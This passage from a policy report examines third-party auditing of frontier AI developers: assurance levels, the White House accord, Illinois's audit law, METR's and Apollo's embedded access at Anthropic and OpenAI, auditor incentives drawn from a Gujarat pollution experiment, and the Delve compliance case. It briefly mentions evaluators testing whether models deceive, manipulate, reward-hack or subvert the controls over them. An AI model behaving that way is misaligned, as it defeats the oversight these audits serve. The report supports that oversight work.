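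An AAL-1 auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. This is useful, but it provides almost no information about the company's other models, and a more skilful tester might have drawn the ability out. The auditor should notice glaring contradictions between the company's policies and its documents, but has little way to check whether the documents describe what people really do.

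At AAL-2 the auditor can find that out, at least in the areas examined. The auditor repeats some of the company's own tests, reads the records of release decisions and asks staff in different departments how they made those decisions. This can show that a company was careless or reported only its most favourable results. The auditor also checks that the examined model is the one in use. A company could still conceal an entire training run.

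An AAL-3 auditor looks for hidden training runs by accounting for the company's computing power. A hidden run can be no larger than the work the company's chips could have done in a given period, minus the work the auditor has matched to known activities. Suppose the chips could have done 100 units of work, the auditor has accounted for 92, and a dangerous model takes 5 units to train. The remaining 8 units may be idle capacity, but until the company shows this, the auditor cannot rule out a hidden model. The calculation fails if the auditor does not know about every chip, including rented ones.

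AAL-4 is designed for a company that has money and determination and will cheat whenever it can. Several audit teams with nothing in common would check the company independently, dismantle samples of its hardware to look for tampering, and offer rewards to employees who report unexplained computing use or theft. This approach is modeled on arms control. The paper suggests that the United States and China might need such audits to verify an agreement on AI safety.

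The proposal treats AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. It estimates, with "very high uncertainty", that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The two highest levels could cost several million dollars a year. These sums are small compared with the cost of building a frontier model, so shortages of experts and of secure ways to share information are probably greater obstacles. The dates for AAL-3 and AAL-4 also depended on large investments starting soon. Staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which all now do this kind of work, helped write the proposal. They know what auditors need, but they also stand to benefit if companies accept it.

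Each level combines factors such as access, time, breadth and the auditor's independence. A real arrangement may offer much of one and little of another. The most informative way to assign it a level is by what the auditor must still take on trust, since a long audit adds little assurance if the auditor examines the wrong systems.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page voluntary agreement. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. According to Mascellino, the accord asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to establish four layers of control:

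- internal controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave, during training as well as use;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that repairs happen.

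The design resembles ordinary corporate auditing and has the advantage of covering training as well as released products. But the accord creates no regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, likewise describes the terms as "police yourselves", along with pressing ahead and projecting optimism.

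The accord had no dates until December, when the White House published a timetable agreed with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical safety controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to have its board committee meet to review compliance, but the timetable sets no deadline for auditors to complete any work.

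The order of the deadlines creates another weakness. A company can choose its auditor a month before it settles the standards the auditor will apply, which it writes itself. Its board committee could then review compliance in January without an audit report, and the company could meet every deadline even if its auditor had done little more than sign a contract.

That contract will largely determine the audit's scope and the auditor's access, because neither Mascellino's summary nor Stan's list of deadlines mentions a minimum for either. The audit could therefore be anything from a document review that falls short of AAL-1 to a serious AAL-2 audit. Neither source mentions a duty to publish. If the audit finds a fault, the board committee is supposed to make sure the company fixes it, but no outside authority can require it to.

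### State laws

Illinois has gone further with its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, which requires developers of frontier AI to have an independent third-party audit every year. This account comes from *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* by Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that contributed to the bill's wording. Developers must also publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, protect their systems and make decisions, and update it annually. Before deploying a new or modified frontier model, they must publish a transparency report.

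The law requires an audit every year, so a company cannot skip one when the timing doesn't suit it. The law also sets rules for access to the results and for their retention and publication, which should make it harder for a company to hide a bad report. But developers write their own frameworks, so if the audit mainly checks compliance with them, a company that promises little would pass more easily, as it does under ISO/IEC 42001.

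An annual audit could take two weeks or six months, so its assurance level can't be judged from its frequency alone. AAL-1 is a reasonable guess for a short examination of one system and the company's documents. Audits would reach AAL-2 only if auditors could also see internal records, question staff freely and repeat some of the company's tests. Publishing a bad finding gives customers and officials a reason to act on it, but the Transparency Coalition does not describe any duty to withdraw the model.

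As the Transparency Coalition describes them, laws passed in California and Virginia prepare for audits but do not oblige any frontier developer to undergo one. California's SB 813 asks a state agency to convene working groups on standards and procedures for independent verification organisations, the American name for such auditors, and AB 1405 sets up a register of them. Virginia's HB 797 orders a study of how to license them, and legislators may consider a bill in early 2027.

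### METR's access at Anthropic

Anthropic has given outside evaluators the most extensive access so far. In September 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving them ongoing, employee-like access. They would check whether it kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had started work.

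The team has six members. The Ukrainian journalist Сизов (2026) quotes the terms at length in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. METR's staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as colleagues. METR will publish its own assessments of the company's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic has given up any right to veto them.

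Anthropic can still require redactions in narrow categories that it has defined in advance, including customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted information. This right is valuable because readers usually cannot tell whether a redaction hides a trade secret or something embarrassing. Anthropic's other evaluators, including the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, have less access and more limited rights to publish.

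Brundage and colleagues counted METR's earlier review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risks among the first AAL-1 audits. The new arrangement gives METR enough access for AAL-2, and METR's ongoing presence resembles AAL-3. But an AAL-3 auditor may examine anything in the company, which an employee usually cannot do. AAL-3 also requires several auditors, reliable records of computing use, payment by someone other than the auditee and an oversight body that reads the unredacted reports. AAL-2 therefore seems the best estimate of what METR can achieve. Even that level will depend on what METR checks, because access alone provides no assurance.

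Anthropic compares the arrangement with banking, where regulators place examiners permanently inside the largest banks. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) rejected the comparison in September, before the detailed terms appeared, arguing that METR has too few staff, is too close to the company and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. The point about authority is the strongest, because a bank examiner works for a government that can punish the bank, while METR can only publish its findings and rely on others to respond. Still, most auditors of frontier models have not had the right to publish without a company veto, and Anthropic would lose public trust if it expelled METR after a critical report.

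### OpenAI's four embedded assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge of employee-level access in September. On 16 November the company announced a pilot with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes its own conclusions, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask assessors to delay publication. The pilot's protocols also provide for a secure environment on OpenAI's premises and a way to resolve disputes.

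Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI, under rules that limit what they can see. They will investigate whether models try to subvert the training or controls meant to keep them, or their successors, in line. They will also study whether training encourages such behaviour, whether tests can bring it out, whether it happens when OpenAI uses models internally, and whether anyone could detect it in a model's reasoning.

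Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project in which Transluce staff will review tests that OpenAI runs on its models after training. The tests check for deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what its developer wanted. Reviewing these tests is an efficient use of six weeks because OpenAI may keep using them for years. But the project examines only one part of OpenAI's safety work.

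NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many safety researchers thought the pilot fell far short of what Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors and welcomed a step that nobody had forced OpenAI to take, but agreed that it did not amount to employee-level access. He also noted that OpenAI presents the pilot as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord, a claim he considered plausible. If the claim is correct, the accord's requirement for an external auditor is easy to meet.

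In December, Apollo said that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that the limits may leave Apollo unable to determine whether the models can act against users, or whether safeguards would detect it. Apollo's work had looked like AAL-2 on a single question, because it covered training and internal use as well as finished models. With less access, it may be closer to AAL-1. Transluce's project examines internal tests, which is an AAL-2 method, but the project is too short and narrow to meet that level as a whole. AAL-1 to AAL-2 is also a reasonable guess for METR and Goodfire at OpenAI, but only a guess.

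| Arrangement | Who sets the scope | Access | Redaction and delay | After a bad finding | Likely level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Mainly the company, in its contract with the auditor | Depends on the contract | Depends on the contract | A board committee oversees repairs | Anything up to AAL-2 |
| Illinois SB 315 | The law and, in part, the developer's own framework | Depends on how the law works in practice | The law has publication rules | Publication puts pressure on the developer | AAL-1, perhaps AAL-2 |
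| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic defines the role, and METR appears to choose its subjects within it | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Anthropic can redact within narrow categories but has no veto | METR publishes, and Anthropic decides what to change | AAL-2, with some features of AAL-3 |
| OpenAI's pilot | OpenAI and each assessor by agreement | Agreed areas only | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays | Assessors publish, and OpenAI decides what to change | AAL-1 to AAL-2, on narrow questions |

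### How a company can limit what an audit finds

A company can get a good report without lying by restricting the audit's scope. Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) cites as a warning a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools. The law's scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much. Frontier developers have more systems to choose from when setting the scope. Suppose a company runs 40 models and versions internally, and one of them lacks a vital safeguard. An auditor who picks 8 at random has an 80% chance of missing it, and if the company picks the 8 instead, it can make sure that model is left out.

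The fix is to give the auditor a complete list of models, including internal ones, and let the auditor choose which to examine and widen the scope as the work proceeds. Brundage and colleagues also propose that the audit report disclose any refusal of access. A company can fairly object to an unlimited scope, since auditing everything would take up the time of the same people who work on safety. It can reasonably negotiate how much the auditor examines, but it doesn't need to choose which parts.

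A company can also grant access late. An auditor who receives a model a few days before its release has no time for difficult tests, and a bad result would disrupt a launch the company has already planned. If the auditor's visits are short, the company can postpone a risky experiment until the auditor has left. Developers may have honest reasons for granting access late, since the final version often does not exist until shortly before release. But they could show auditors earlier versions, and an auditor who is already on the premises can review a major training run when it begins.

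Auditors find it harder to avoid relying on company statements. An AAL-1 auditor accepts written assurances about how the company trained its model, and even an honest manager may not know that a team skipped a step. Auditors can compare the company's public statements with its private documents, sample its logs at random and interview the people who did the work. Protected channels for whistleblowers help reveal what is missing from the records. Auditors also need expertise as well as access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) cites Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, who stressed the need for skilled evaluators and repeatable tests. Hugging Face is in early talks with Anthropic about evaluation work.

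Finally, a company may keep the auditor's findings from the public, and it has some good reasons to do so. Anthropic says that certain safety information would help malicious actors and that other details, such as those about computing power and training, are commercially sensitive. A report that explained exactly how to defeat a safeguard would be dangerous until the company fixed the safeguard, which justifies a short delay in publication. Privacy law and export controls can also restrict what an auditor may see or publish.

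But the same rules can hide a failure. If a company redacts its computing use as a trade secret, readers cannot judge whether the auditor has ruled out a hidden training run. A scheme can limit the damage by setting, before the audit begins, the permitted reasons for redaction and the longest permitted delay, and by sending the full report to someone outside the company's management. It can also let auditors describe the limits of their work. Apollo secured that right from OpenAI and used it in its December statement, so if its final report finds no subversion, readers will know that the restrictions may be part of the reason.

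Confidentiality justifies limiting what auditors publish more than it justifies refusing them access. Companies considering a merger already let selected outsiders study their secrets in closed "clean rooms". An AI developer could do the same, or divide sensitive material among several auditors so that none of them sees all of it. The software group OpenMined has worked with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute on a way to protect both the company's model and the evaluator's tests, though so far only with small AI systems that are not in commercial use. The tests need protection because an auditor who works on the company's premises and equipment may reveal what they are testing for.

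Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do, when a company refuses access without an adequate reason. The auditor would treat the missing evidence as a reason for doubt and report it, and an arbitrator would settle disputes. Without such a rule, a company with something to hide does better by refusing than by cooperating.

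## Choosing, paying and supervising the certifier

An auditor with full access may still have a reason to overlook problems it finds. In most certification schemes, the auditee chooses the certifier, negotiates the fee and decides whether to renew the contract, so a certifier that denies certification may lose the client. In AI too, safety claims still rely entirely on tests by developers or by assessors the developers select, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026). The White House accord does not change this.

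### How a paying client gets a lenient certifier

A simple inequality shows how strong the temptation is. Let R be the future business a certifier would lose by failing a client, and c the money it saves by skipping the work. Let q be the chance that someone detects a false pass, and L what the certifier then loses in damages, reputation or the right to practise. A certifier that cares only about money will grant a false pass when

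R + c > q × L.

Suppose, for illustration, that R is $200,000, c is $50,000 and q is 2%. The certifier then gains from the false pass unless detection would cost it more than $12.5 million. The inequality leaves out professional standards and conscience, which most certifiers have, but scrupulous certifiers will lose clients to less scrupulous ones.

A company can take advantage of this without bribing anyone. It can ask several certifiers how they would treat a doubtful result and hire the one with the mildest answer, so certifiers can profit from a reputation for leniency. Certifiers also compete on price and speed, and they can be cheaper and faster by doing very little testing. A client that wants only the certificate has little reason to pay for more.

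A related conflict arises when a certifier also sells advice. A firm that designs a company's safety procedures and then examines them is judging its own work, and a bad result would embarrass the firm as well as its client. American law restricts the other services that auditors may sell to the listed companies they audit.

Credit ratings provide some evidence that the size of the client matters. A 2011 study by Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the first agency plausibly had more business at stake. This fits the theory, but companies that bring in a lot of business may differ from others in ways that also affect their ratings. An experiment can rule out that kind of explanation.

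### The Gujarat experiment

The best experimental evidence comes from factories in India. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with Gujarat's pollution regulator to change how auditors were chosen, paid and checked.

Since 1996 Gujarat had required plants with high pollution potential to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visited three times, measured pollutants in the air and water, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator. The rules looked strict. Each audit team needed members with degrees in relevant sciences, and the regulator recertified the team every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose its certification.

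Even so, regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Some auditors were evidently reporting measurements they had not taken.

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. About half, chosen at random, kept the old system. The others received a package of four changes:

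- Assignment: a random draw decided which auditor each plant had to use.
- Payment: a central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover an average audit and a small profit.
- Re-checks: engineering colleges, which did not compete for these audits, repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They arrived unannounced, typically ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants in the same places.
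- Accuracy pay: in the second year, the half of auditors whose readings came closest to the re-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit. The next quarter earned 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

To compare the two systems, the researchers also had the colleges re-check some plants under the old rules near the end of the second year.

| Result | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
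| Readings that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Airborne particle readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| The same, according to the re-checks | 19% | 14% |
| Average gap between auditors' readings and re-checks, in standard deviations | 0.30 too low | About 0.09 too low |

"Just below" means between 75% and 100% of the legal limit. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, while the re-checks found that 59% did. Auditors seem to have chosen numbers that would pass without looking suspiciously good.

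The reform cut false passes by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report that a reading met the standard when they audited plants in the reformed system. The improvement therefore did not depend on recruiting more honest auditors. Higher pay alone also seems an unlikely explanation. Auditors earned 21,000 rupees more per audit, but Duflo and colleagues estimated that taking the measurements properly would cost an extra 26,000. An auditor could have made more money by accepting the higher fee and continuing to invent the readings.

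About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group than in the comparison group. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. Part of the difference came from a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping the highest 1% of readings cuts the reduction to 0.11 standard deviations, though the researchers had reason to think the extreme readings were real. J-PAL, a research network the researchers belong to, puts the reduction at 28% in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*.

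Even so, the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The dirtiest plants made most of the improvement, probably because accurate audits gave plants a reason to clean up only where the regulator would act on the results, and it kept its harshest penalties for the worst polluters. Plants that polluted more than ten times the limit faced a closure warning or disconnection from utilities over 70% of the time, compared with under 10% for plants less than 50% above the limit.

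The experiment tested the four changes only as a package, so the contribution of each is unknown. Reported pollution rose sharply when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but other things could have changed at the same time. The researchers argue that the changes depended on one another. Without re-checks, a plant could secretly pay its assigned auditor for a good report. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would win an auditor business even with re-checks.

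In 2015 Gujarat began using software to assign auditors at random across the state, so that neither the regulator nor the auditor can influence the choice. J-PAL says plants now pay a fixed price for their audits. The company being audited can therefore still pay for the audit, as long as it can't choose the auditor or negotiate the fee. But the experiment lasted only two years, and the researchers warn that the effect could fade, for instance if re-checkers began to collude with auditors.

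### What carries over to AI

An AI developer that hires its own certifier can reward leniency just as a textile plant in Gujarat could, and probably has more money to do so. Gujarat's existing safeguards resembled much of what people propose for AI: qualifications, periodic rotation and the threat of losing a licence. They did not prevent false reports when plants chose their auditors and nobody checked the measurements.

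Re-checking is harder to apply to AI systems. A second team can measure the same pollutant at the same outlet with the same equipment, but an AI system may have changed since the audit and can answer the same question differently each time. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice in 1% of conversations and two honest auditors each run 500, one could easily find three failures and the other eight. Paying them by how closely they agree after a single audit would mostly reward luck, so accuracy pay would need to average results over many tests.

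A scheme can make part of an AI audit repeatable by requiring the auditor to save its questions, the answers and a fixed copy of the system. Another team could then rerun a random sample of the tests. This would catch an auditor that invented its results, but not one that chose easy questions. Rerunning tests also wouldn't settle whether the company's safety staff are independent enough, because there is no correct answer to compare with the auditor's judgement.

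An overseer could check such judgements by planting a known fault and seeing whether the auditor reports it. Duflo and colleagues mention a related idea from Rahman, who argued in 2012 for changing something at random and rewarding the inspector for noticing. An AI developer could, with the overseer's knowledge, remove one safeguard from a test copy of a model or insert a contradictory record into its safety files. This would measure the auditor's attention as well as its honesty. The planted faults would need to vary, because auditors would soon learn to look for familiar ones.

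In a young field, paying auditors for accuracy can also penalize an auditor who discovers a danger that nobody else knows how to test for, because a re-check with ordinary methods will not detect it. A scheme should let the auditor demonstrate the problem before treating the finding as an error.

The market for AI auditors is also much smaller. In Gujarat, 42 firms worked as auditors in the first year, and more firms wanted to join the reformed system than it could use. Only a handful of organisations can examine the most advanced AI models, and some specialise in different risks. An auditor may need months to learn how a developer works. For complex audits, Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year, which would save auditors from repeating that preparation every year.

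### The Delve case

In March 2026 a former customer of Delve, an American startup, accused it of selling false evidence of compliance. Delve's software helps companies prepare for security audits such as SOC 2, and Delve promised to cut that preparation from months to days. Its founders left MIT to build the company, which soon reached a $300 million valuation, according to The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper.

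The accuser, writing under the pseudonym DeepDelver (2026), alleged in *Delve* that the company gave customers ready-made evidence, including minutes of board meetings that never took place. Delve also allegedly did the auditors' job by writing their tests and conclusions, then sent customers to audit firms that signed them with little or no checking.

The allegations rest partly on a spreadsheet that Delve left open to the public in December 2025, with links to customers' draft reports. DeepDelver examined 494 SOC 2 files and found the same oddly worded sentence about security software in 493 of them. That is 99.8% of the files, but it doesn't measure how much of their text was identical. Companies often use standard wording to describe their controls, so shared sentences alone prove little.

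The findings that auditors were supposed to have reached independently are harder to explain. Of the files, 259 were Type II reports, which cover how controls worked over a period. According to DeepDelver, all 259 gave the same test results. Each stated that no security incident had occurred, in a sentence missing the same word, and that the company had made no significant changes to key staff or their responsibilities. In every report, the check for cybersecurity insurance ended with an irrelevant remark about incidents.

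A rough calculation shows how unlikely the staffing result is. If each company had just a 5% chance of a significant change during its audit period, and the changes were independent, the chance that none of the 259 had one would be

0.95²⁵⁹ ≈ 0.0000017,

or about 1 in 600,000. Some drafts already contained the auditor's favourable verdict although the customer had not yet described its systems. The files were drafts, so an auditor could in principle have done the work later and corrected them. But a verdict written before the auditor knows what it is examining is a serious warning sign, even in a draft.

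Delve denies the main accusation in its *Response to Misleading Claims*, which says that the company is an automation platform and does not conduct audits or issue compliance reports. Delve's chief executive acknowledged the exposed document in an email to customers, which DeepDelver reproduces, but said that their audit reports remained valid. The denial does not settle who wrote the reports' conclusions, because an outside auditor could issue a report that Delve had drafted.

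Delve later removed some audit firms from its network and offered customers free re-audits, according to the Mexican university UDLAP's summary of TechCrunch's reporting. The summary also says that Delve called its templates starting points, and that its chief executive admitted it "grew too fast and fell short" of its own standards. Y Combinator, the startup accelerator that had backed Delve, parted ways with it. The AICPA, which sets the standards for SOC 2, announced that it was looking into anonymous allegations about a compliance vendor it did not name. It said it would act against members who had broken its rules and refer unlicensed firms to state authorities. These responses do not establish that the allegations are true.

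The account also shows how competition can reward a weak audit. DeepDelver's employer negotiated Delve's price down from $15,000 to $6,000, which also covered another certification and a security test. The employer lacked the time to rewrite policies it knew were inaccurate, so it adopted them anyway, and it kept quiet when the resulting claims helped it pursue sales. If this account is accurate, the vendor, the auditor and the paying customer all gained, at least at first, while the businesses that relied on the report bore the risk.

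### Comparing reports across clients

Someone who read only one of these reports might have noticed the clumsy wording, but could not have seen that hundreds of companies had received the same findings. Customers usually keep SOC 2 reports confidential, so even suspicious buyers have few to compare. An overseer with access to many reports could have looked for repeated text, implausibly similar results and verdicts that came before the evidence.

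The AICPA already requires enrolled audit firms to have other accountants review their work. But AICPA's *Peer Review Summary* (2025) sets the interval at three years, long enough for a firm to issue many bad reports. Lema's *The Gap in AICPA Peer Review for New CPA Firms* points out that new firms can also sell reports before their first review.

In May 2026 the AICPA told peer reviewers that checking a single SOC 2 file is often not enough. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026) explains that they should ask whether the firm under review finished its work implausibly fast and how much it relied on outside software. If they see warning signs, they will often compare about five reports from different partners in the firm, and reports from earlier years, to look for identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests.

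A sample of five reports is sensible if copying is widespread, but it can miss occasional copying. A reviewer needs at least two copied reports to notice a match. If a firm copied half of its reports from one template, a random sample of five would contain at least two of them 81% of the time. If it copied a fifth, the chance would be only 26%. It would be better to require certifiers to file every report with the overseer, whose software could compare them all while keeping them confidential.

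Comparing text will become less useful, since a certifier can use a language model to word each report differently, so the overseer should also compare results. In Gujarat, the problem was visible only across many readings, because too many fell just below the limit. For AI certificates, the overseer could look for certifiers that never fail anyone or that spend almost the same number of hours testing very different systems. A certifier may have an innocent reason, such as unusually good clients, so these patterns should lead to an inspection before any punishment. The inspector can check dated test logs and ask the people who supposedly ran the tests to explain them.

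### Accreditation and inspection of auditors

Accreditation can screen out certifiers that lack the skills or staff for the work. It is less effective against those that can do a good audit but choose not to. Gujarat's auditors were already certified when they filed their false reports, and at least some did much better work once the incentives changed. An accreditation body therefore needs to check completed audits as well as qualifications.

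American financial auditing offers a model for supervising AI certifiers. In 2002 the Sarbanes-Oxley Act placed the auditors of listed companies under the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a private nonprofit that decides who may audit these companies, investigates auditors and imposes fines. According to the Journal of Accountancy, the board's inspectors found far fewer audits with insufficient evidence in their 2025 inspections than in 2024. That is encouraging, but one year's improvement could also mean that auditors have learned what inspectors look for.

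A similar body for AI would need to avoid the conflict of interest it polices. If certifiers could choose among several accreditation bodies, they could shop for a lenient one, just as their clients shop for lenient certifiers. One way to prevent this is to make a single body responsible for each kind of audit. Another is to have outside experts re-check a sample of the body's inspections, much as the AICPA already asks specialists to review some of its reviewers' conclusions.

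### Pooled fees and assigned auditors

The Federation of American Scientists proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit AI auditors, pay them from industry fees and assign them to audits. Auditors would then have much less reason to please a particular client. In the earlier example, if assignment reduced R to zero and re-checks raised q to 20%, the penalty needed to deter the false pass would fall from $12.5 million to just over $250,000.

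The proposal combines two of the changes from Gujarat, central payment and outside assignment. Its four main recommendations do not include random re-checks or pay for accuracy, although the clearinghouse could include both in its oversight of auditors. It should, because an assigned auditor that nobody checks can still save money by skipping tests, or accept favours from the company.

A greater difficulty is that a developer with something to hide could choose not to join the fee scheme. Gujarat had a similar problem even though its audits were compulsory. About 30% of eligible plants filed no report in a typical year, and the results suggest that under the old system especially dirty plants were among them. Government agencies and large customers could make the scheme harder to avoid by buying only from developers that take part.

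The clearinghouse would also hold a lot of power, because its officials could pick auditors who were friendly or hostile to a particular developer. The proposal itself warns that recent Supreme Court decisions expose federal agencies to more partisan influence. A public lottery among qualified auditors would limit this danger. Developers should be able to object to an auditor with a conflict of interest, such as a stake in a competitor, but they should have to provide evidence for each objection. Otherwise, a company could reject auditors until it got the one it wanted.

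Europe has taken a smaller step in this direction by having the European Commission assign certifiers to some developers of high-risk systems. These developers still pay the certifier, but they cannot easily reward it for leniency if they have no say in who gets the next job.

### Cooling-off periods and liability

Rotation forces a company to change auditors after a few years, and the new auditor may notice what the old one had learned to ignore. Three former heads of the American securities regulator supported compulsory rotation during the debate over Sarbanes-Oxley, but Congress did not adopt it. Gujarat's three-year limit shows that rotation alone is weak, because if companies still choose their next auditor, a lenient auditor can expect plenty of work from other companies.

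An evaluator who hopes to work for an AI developer next year may hesitate to publish a damaging report about it, especially after months in its office. A scheme could impose a cooling-off period that bars evaluators from joining a company for a year or two after auditing it. This would limit evaluators' job options in a field with few employers, so the rule should cover those who shape the conclusions but not those who only run routine tests. The certifier could also pay departing staff for part of the waiting period.

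Liability would make certifiers bear more of the cost of a false pass. In the Delve case, IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that legal exposure may instead fall on companies that relied on flawed certifications. It advises them to get written confirmation that the auditor ran its own tests. Such a statement is easy for an honest auditor to give, and would make it easier to sue one who lied.

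Damages deter a certifier only if it can pay them. A small organisation with $2 million in assets cannot pay $12.5 million in damages. Compulsory insurance would help victims recover their losses, and insurers might inspect certifiers before covering them. But holding certifiers liable for every danger they missed would discourage careful organisations from certifying frontier models, where even a good audit can overlook something. A fairer rule would make certifiers liable for claiming tests they did not run or ignoring evidence they had, but not for honest mistakes made with competent methods.

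### Licensing and the supply of auditors

In 2026, American policy was still unsettled on how hard it should be to become an AI auditor. California was setting up a register of auditors, while Virginia was only studying how to license them. The Federation of American Scientists wants formal accreditation with clear minimum standards, which would stop a company from hiring an obviously unqualified auditor and calling the audit independent.

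The main argument against strict entry rules is that they would leave too few auditors. METR already works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, and every new legal duty to commission an audit will increase demand for such organisations. A rule requiring five years' experience auditing frontier models would exclude almost everyone, because the work is so new. Gujarat's rules were much less strict, requiring at least two members of each four-person team to have a year's experience. Established auditors may also favour high standards partly because such standards keep competitors out.

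Duflo and colleagues note that auditors in concentrated markets have more reason to protect their reputations, but add that this has not been enough to keep American audits reliable without regulation. In AI, a shortage of auditors would also weaken the best remedy for auditor shopping, which is to choose the auditor by lottery. If only three organisations can do an audit and two are ruled out because they have advised the developer, the lottery can only pick the third.

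A licence could instead cover less at first and expand with the auditor's record. New organisations would show that they have the skills for a particular kind of test, disclose their clients and funders, and begin with less dangerous systems. The overseer would re-check their first few audits before anyone could rely on them. This would avoid the gap in accounting, where new firms can sell reports before a review. Auditors that did well could move on to frontier models. Established auditors would face random re-checks and could lose their licence for a kind of test they repeatedly got wrong.

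## Setting tests and pass marks that resist gaming

Even an honest, well-supervised certifier will grant false passes if its test is easy to game. Suppose the heart attack test for the medical chatbot only counts the answers that tell the user to call an ambulance. The company could make the chatbot add that advice to every answer, including answers about hiccups. The chatbot would get a perfect score, but its users would soon learn to ignore the warning.

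This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. Before anyone cared about the count, the chatbots that recommended ambulances were probably the ones that recognised heart attacks. Once a certificate depends on the count, companies look for the easiest way to raise it. The certifier can block this shortcut by adding conversations about harmless complaints and counting needless alarms, but every measure leaves something out, and companies have the time and money to find it.

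### Swapping one version for another

Burnat and Davidson's example of a video platform that swaps thumbnails or captions shows how badly a safety score can fail. In their model, software rates each version of an item from 0 to 1, and the platform's score is the average rating of what it recommends. The auditor accepts any platform that scores, say, 0.20 or less.

Let M be this score and H the share of recommendations that are harmful. The auditor can measure M but wants a guarantee about H. If every harmful version has a rating of at least a, then the harmful recommendations alone contribute at least a × H to the score, so

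H ≤ M ÷ a.

The guarantee therefore weakens as the lowest rating that any harmful version receives falls. Burnat and Davidson constructed a catalogue with four harmless items and three harmful ones. The software rated the original version of each harmful item between 0.85 and 0.95, and an equally harmful second version between 0.10 and 0.15. With a = 0.10, the guarantee caps harmful videos at 0.20 ÷ 0.10 = 2.0, or 200% of recommendations. This is useless because the share can never exceed 100%, so a platform could recommend only harmful videos and still pass.

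To fix this, the auditor publishes groups of versions that mean the same thing and gives every version the highest rating in its group. Swapping versions within a group then no longer changes the score. The lowest rating of a harmful version rises to 0.85, so at most 0.20 ÷ 0.85 ≈ 23.5% of recommendations can be harmful. Using each group's average rating would also make swapping pointless, but would give a weaker guarantee.

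| Rating used | Lowest rating of a harmful version | Most harm the limit of 0.20 permits | Harm if the platform maximises its own benefit | Platform's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The version's own | 0.10 | 200% (no guarantee) | 100% | 0.82 |
| Average of its group | 0.475 | 42% | 15% | 0.68 |
| Highest in its group | 0.85 | 23.5% | 7% | 0.67 |

The guarantee is a mathematical result, but the data are synthetic. Burnat and Davidson invented the ratings and the platform's benefit, which stands for something like viewing time, and generated 500 random catalogues. The repair cut average harmful exposure in these catalogues from 100% to about 12%. Each catalogue contained the mild-looking harmful versions by design, so the result does not show how often real platforms could use this trick.

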